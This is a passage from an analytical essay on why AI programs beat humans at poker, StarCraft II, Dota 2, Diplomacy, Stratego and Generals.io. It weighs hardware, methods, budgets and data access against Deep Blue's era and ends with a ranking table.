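The first row is probably too pessimistic. The computer scientist David Patterson recalled performance doubling every 18 months in *David Patterson Says It's Time for New Computer Architectures and Software Languages* (IEEE Spectrum, 2018), but single processors had stopped improving that fast about a decade before Cepheus. Thompson, Ge and Manso, in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), put the improvement in chips between Deep Blue and AlphaGo at a factor of 100, which over 19 years means a doubling about every 2.9 years. The last two rows are therefore the best guide, and they imply that the world's fastest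 computer would have needed 5 to 11 years to do the same work.

ASCI Red would also have had barely enough disk space for Cepheus's data, even after compression. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000* lists the machine with 12.5 terabytes.

Dota 2 was much further out of reach. ASCI Red managed 1.338 × 10<sup>12</sup> calculations a second in a standard test. By the day of the OG match, OpenAI Five's training had taken about 6.7 × 10<sup>22</sup>, counting only the processors that updated the network. ASCI Red would have needed

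6.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> / 1.338 × 10<sup>12</sup> ≈ 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> seconds

or about 1,600 years. The two machines did not calculate to the same precision, so this is only a rough comparison, but no reasonable correction would bring Dota 2 within reach of a 1997 laboratory.

Pluribus does not fit this explanation well. Computing its basic strategy for six-player poker took 12,400 core hours in 2019, or 1.4 processor-years. If processor speed doubled every 2.5 years, ASCI Red could have done the same work in 25 days. If it doubled every three years, the work would have taken nine days, and if every 18 months, about four years. A government laboratory therefore probably had enough processing power to compute the strategy in 1997, the year Deep Blue won, if anybody had known how.

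### Hardware and software in chess and Go

Chess and Go provide a longer record of how computing power affects playing strength. Thompson and colleagues compared the ratings and computing power of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and 104 Go programs from 1990 or later. Ten times as much computing power was associated with a rating 242 points higher in chess and 246 points higher in Go. A program with a lead of that size has an expected score of about 80%. Computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in strength among the chess programs and 49% among the Go programs.

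The figure for chess probably overstates hardware's contribution. Software improved over the same decades, so comparing old programs with new ones cannot easily separate the two effects. Thompson and colleagues cite a study finding that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary PC from 1994, whereas Deep Blue needed 480 special chips to do so in 1997. To support their claim that more computing caused the improvement, Thompson and colleagues cite experiments in which extra computing improved results, but these experiments do not show how much of the past improvement came from it.

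Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found a more even split. Chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, and Go programs had gained about one handicap stone a year over three decades. Grace found the evidence consistent with hardware accounting for about half the progress in each game, but called the chess estimates very noisy.

Some of Grace's evidence comes from tests that changed only one thing. In the 1970s the programmer Ken Thompson played versions of his chess program Belle against each other. Each extra level of search was worth about 200 points at first, and less once the program was rated above 2000. Another estimate was that one more level took about six times the speed. Together these figures imply

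200 / log<sub>10</sub> 6 ≈ 257 points

for ten times the speed, close to the 242 that Neil Thompson and colleagues found. On the software side, the best chess program of early 2006 was about 250 points weaker than the best program of 2013 on the same number of processors. Nearly all of that gain came in one jump, however, so it may not be typical. A Swedish rating list illustrates how hard the two are to separate, because its organisers switched to faster computers in 2008 at about the same time as a much stronger program appeared.

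Programmers also write software for the machines of their day, so the answer depends on the machine used for the comparison. The forum post *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes two matches to address this. One would measure how little computing a new program needs to beat an old one running on its original hardware, and the other how much computing the old program needs to beat the new one on a modern machine.

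### Methods carried over from earlier games

Researchers working on the later games could start from methods that had already worked elsewhere, while chess programmers had little to copy. The table shows what researchers borrowed for each game and what they had to invent.

| Game | Borrowed | New |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player limit poker | CFR, from earlier poker programs | CFR+ and a way to compress its data |
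| No-limit poker | CFR, and learned evaluation in DeepStack | Safe ways to solve part of a hand during play |
| StarCraft II | Imitation followed by self-play, as in AlphaGo | The league of exploiters, and rewards for following human strategies |
| Dota 2 | Self-play and PPO | Team spirit, surgery and training on a huge scale |
| Diplomacy | Imitation, self-play and equilibrium search | piKL, and messages tied to planned moves |

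The later programs used methods that came mainly from work on Go and from each other. Hardly any came from Deep Blue, whose evaluation function covered only chess and whose search relied on both players seeing the whole board. Some researchers brought methods from one program to the next. Noam Brown, for example, worked on Claudico, Libratus and Pluribus before helping to build Cicero.

Poker shows most clearly that better methods did what faster machines could not have done. According to *Solving Heads-Up Limit Texas Hold'em*, researchers solved Rhode Island hold'em, a small game invented for research, in 2005. It has about 4 million information sets. Ten years later the Alberta group solved a game with 1.38 × 10<sup>13</sup>, about 3.5 million times as many. The 2005 solution used linear programming, a general method for finding the best solution under a set of constraints. Bowling and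 colleagues explain that its memory needs grow with the square of the number of information sets, whereas those of CFR grow only in proportion to it. The old method would therefore have needed

(3.5 × 10<sup>6</sup>)² ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>13</sup>

times as much memory as in 2005. No improvement in hardware over ten years comes anywhere near that.

Carnegie Mellon's two later poker programs also differed greatly in the computing they needed. Libratus used over 15 million core hours in 2017, about 1,200 times as many as Pluribus's blueprint strategy took in 2019, even though Pluribus played the larger game. The two figures may not cover exactly the same work, but processors became less than three times as fast in those two years, so faster hardware probably explains little of the difference.

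Borrowed methods gave researchers a head start, even though they failed where the new games were hard. AlphaGo's kind of self-play left gaps in StarCraft II, and in Diplomacy it produced a partner that people did not understand. The inventions these games needed were mostly repairs to methods that already partly worked, and researchers made them within a few years, whereas chess programmers spent decades improving evaluation functions by hand.

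### Teams and budgets

StarCraft looks like the best evidence that money mattered. Small academic teams made slow progress for 13 years, and then DeepMind reached the top league in three years, using 384 specialised chips in its final training run. If only the budget changed, the budget must explain the faster progress.

But the methods changed at the same time. DeepMind announced its StarCraft II project eight months after AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, and the transformer, which brought the largest single gain in AlphaStar's network design, dates from 2017. Even a rich laboratory could not have used AlphaGo's methods or the transformer in 2010. Because DeepMind brought both money and new methods to StarCraft, we can't separate their effects from the game's history alone. AlphaStar's results do give some support to method and data, since imitation alone placed it above 84% of human players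 before the expensive league stage began.

Poker is the clearest evidence that progress did not require a large team, deep learning or a corporate budget. Four people solved the limit game with Cepheus, and Brown and Sandholm built both Libratus and Pluribus, neither of which used deep learning. DeepStack did, but it played on a single graphics card. Some of these projects needed a great deal of computing, which the Cepheus team got from research computers in Canada.

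Money is also a weak explanation for why chess took longer. IBM backed Deep Blue for eight years, so chess had a large sponsor at the end. It had none for most of the time before that. An earlier sponsor might have brought the win forward, but would have had slower chips to work with.

### Replays, message logs and programming access

A learning program has to play an enormous number of games, and for a commercial video game, only the owner can easily arrange that. Researchers didn't have that kind of access when Buro and Furtak wrote in 2004, but they later got it for StarCraft II and Dota 2. Blizzard also supplied recordings of human games, and Cicero's developers had webDiplomacy's message logs.

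Access to a game did not by itself produce strong play. Outside programs could play the original StarCraft from 2009 but were still weak seven years later. Nor did the later games have a clear advantage over chess in access, since chess programmers could write the rules into their own software and had records of grandmaster games. Poker researchers could also program the rules themselves, and none of the main poker programs learned from human games.

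Data from human games mattered in StarCraft II, where AlphaStar learned hardly anything without it, and in Diplomacy, where Cicero had to learn how people negotiate. OpenAI Five trained without expert games, but it needed access to Dota 2 itself for self-play.

### Did Diplomacy have to wait for language models?

Full-press Diplomacy seems to need a program that can hold a conversation. Programs could not write fluent, relevant English on any subject until large language models appeared around 2019. On this view, nobody could have built Cicero much before 2022, however good its tactics.

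Cicero's results weaken this argument, because its success came more from its tactics than from its dialogue. Programs had also negotiated with structured proposals since Diplomat in the 1980s. A program with Cicero's tactics and a set of standard offers might have scored well against people who agreed to use the same offers.

It could not have played anonymously among people who typed whatever they liked, though, as Cicero did. That version of the challenge required language models. The wait for them did not delay success for long, because programs were also slow to become good at the tactics. SearchBot did not reach the top 2% of players in the game without messages until 2020.

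### Stratego, 2025

Stratego is a useful test of these explanations because two very different teams worked on it. In this board game, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, then moves them one at a time. A piece's rank stays hidden until it battles an enemy piece, and a player wins by capturing the opponent's flag. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the number of possible game states as 10<sup>535</sup>.

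DeepMind made the first serious attempt at Stratego with DeepNash. DeepMind (2022) reported that the program had reached the top three on Gravon, the largest online Stratego site. Gravon's owner, Thorsten Jungblut, recalled in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that many players had thought no program would ever compete with people. But DeepNash did not surpass the best human players. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes an industrial effort that took several years, dozens of researchers and millions of dollars' worth of computing.

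Sokota and colleagues, who work at American universities, then built Ataraxos for a few thousand dollars. It played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the ranking. Ataraxos won 15, lost one and drew four. If the two had been equally strong, Ataraxos would have won at least 15 of 16 decisive games in about one of every 3,900 such series.

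Niemeijer played under better conditions than people had in most earlier matches against machines. He received $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He had time to prepare between games and knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for weaknesses and keep using any he found. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 demonstration games against visitors at the 2025 world championship.

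The search methods from hold'em did not work in Stratego. DeepStack kept track of every hand its opponent might hold, which is practical with 1,326 possible hands, but Stratego has more than 10<sup>33</sup> possible arrangements of pieces. Ataraxos uses a network to predict the hidden pieces. Before each move, it draws likely arrangements from this network, plays out its options from them and shifts its choice towards the moves that turn out best. In the match, it ran 1,000 playouts, each 40 moves deep, and took about 1.3 seconds a move.

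Ataraxos was also trained in a new way. Self-play in games with hidden information tends to cycle through strategies without getting stronger, which DeepMind handled with a league in StarCraft II. Sokota and colleagues instead penalised Ataraxos for straying too far from random play. They began with a strong penalty and large changes to the network, then reduced both together as training went on. This kept learning stable without a league or human games. They also trained only on moves that had turned out much better or worse than expected, which made each round of training about 2.5 times as fast.

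The final training took 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a week, and the network for guessing pieces took four for four days:

16 × 7 × 24 + 4 × 4 × 24 = 3,072 chip-hours

Sokota and colleagues estimate that the main training used about 1/500 as much computing as DeepNash's and 1/30 as many games. Playing fewer games accounts for a factor of 30, so the remaining factor of about 17 must come from using less computing per game. Both newer chips and a very fast simulator that the team wrote for graphics processors contributed to this.

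This is strong evidence that a team can beat a hard game without a large budget, but weaker evidence about what it costs to be first. Sokota and colleagues could learn from DeepNash, and the few thousand dollars covered training the finished design, not salaries or failed experiments. Cheap computing still mattered, since even a small academic team could use chips that nobody could have bought in 2003. But the richer team had tried first and fallen short, and new methods accounted for most of the improvement.

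Sokota and colleagues used the same approach for three other games. In Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces a side, their program won all four of its 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players. The approach also set records in the cooperative card game Hanabi and beat the best earlier programs at *dou dizhu*, a popular Chinese card game for three players.

### Generals.io, 2026

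Generals.io is closer to StarCraft. Two players expand their armies across a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares, see only the squares next to their own territory, and try to capture each other's base. Both move at the same time, every half second. Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained a program for it in seven days on four graphics processors (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Lisý and Schmid had earlier helped build DeepStack.

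The program came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It trained only by playing against its current version, without human games or a league, and its only reward came from the win or loss at the end of each game. An earlier program by Straka and Schmid, which used expert recordings, extra rewards and a group of opponents, had reached only the top 25.

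At first the program hardly ever found the enemy base by chance, so it learned nothing from its games. Straka and colleagues solved this by starting the two bases a few squares apart and moving them further apart as the program improved. They also wrote a simulator that can run more than 40 million turns a second on one graphics processor. An earlier simulator ran fewer than 9,000 a second on a 64-thread processor.

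These results raise the possibility that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five used more machinery than they needed, but they don't prove it. Generals.io is far simpler than StarCraft II or Dota 2, and it has only several thousand active players, so its best players may be easier to beat. Its simple rules also let the team write its own simulator. Nobody outside Blizzard could easily do that for StarCraft II, so access matters more for large commercial games than for small ones.

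### Ranking the causes

The causes below are ranked by how much worse the result would have been if researchers had had only what the Deep Blue team had in 1997, with 1 for the cause that mattered most. The ranks are judgements, and they are least certain for StarCraft II, where the same laboratory supplied the methods, the money and much of the data.

| Game | Computing | Methods | Budgets | Data and access | Main reason |
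|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player limit poker | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Older methods needed an impossible amount of memory |
| No-limit poker | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | A 1997 supercomputer could probably have computed Pluribus's blueprint |
| StarCraft II | 2 | 1 | 3= | 3= | Programs stayed weak for years after researchers gained access |
| Dota 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | Mostly standard methods, but on a scale impossible in 1997 |
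| Diplomacy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | Cicero needed language models, piKL and records of human negotiation |
| Stratego | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | A small team succeeded where a much larger budget had fallen short |
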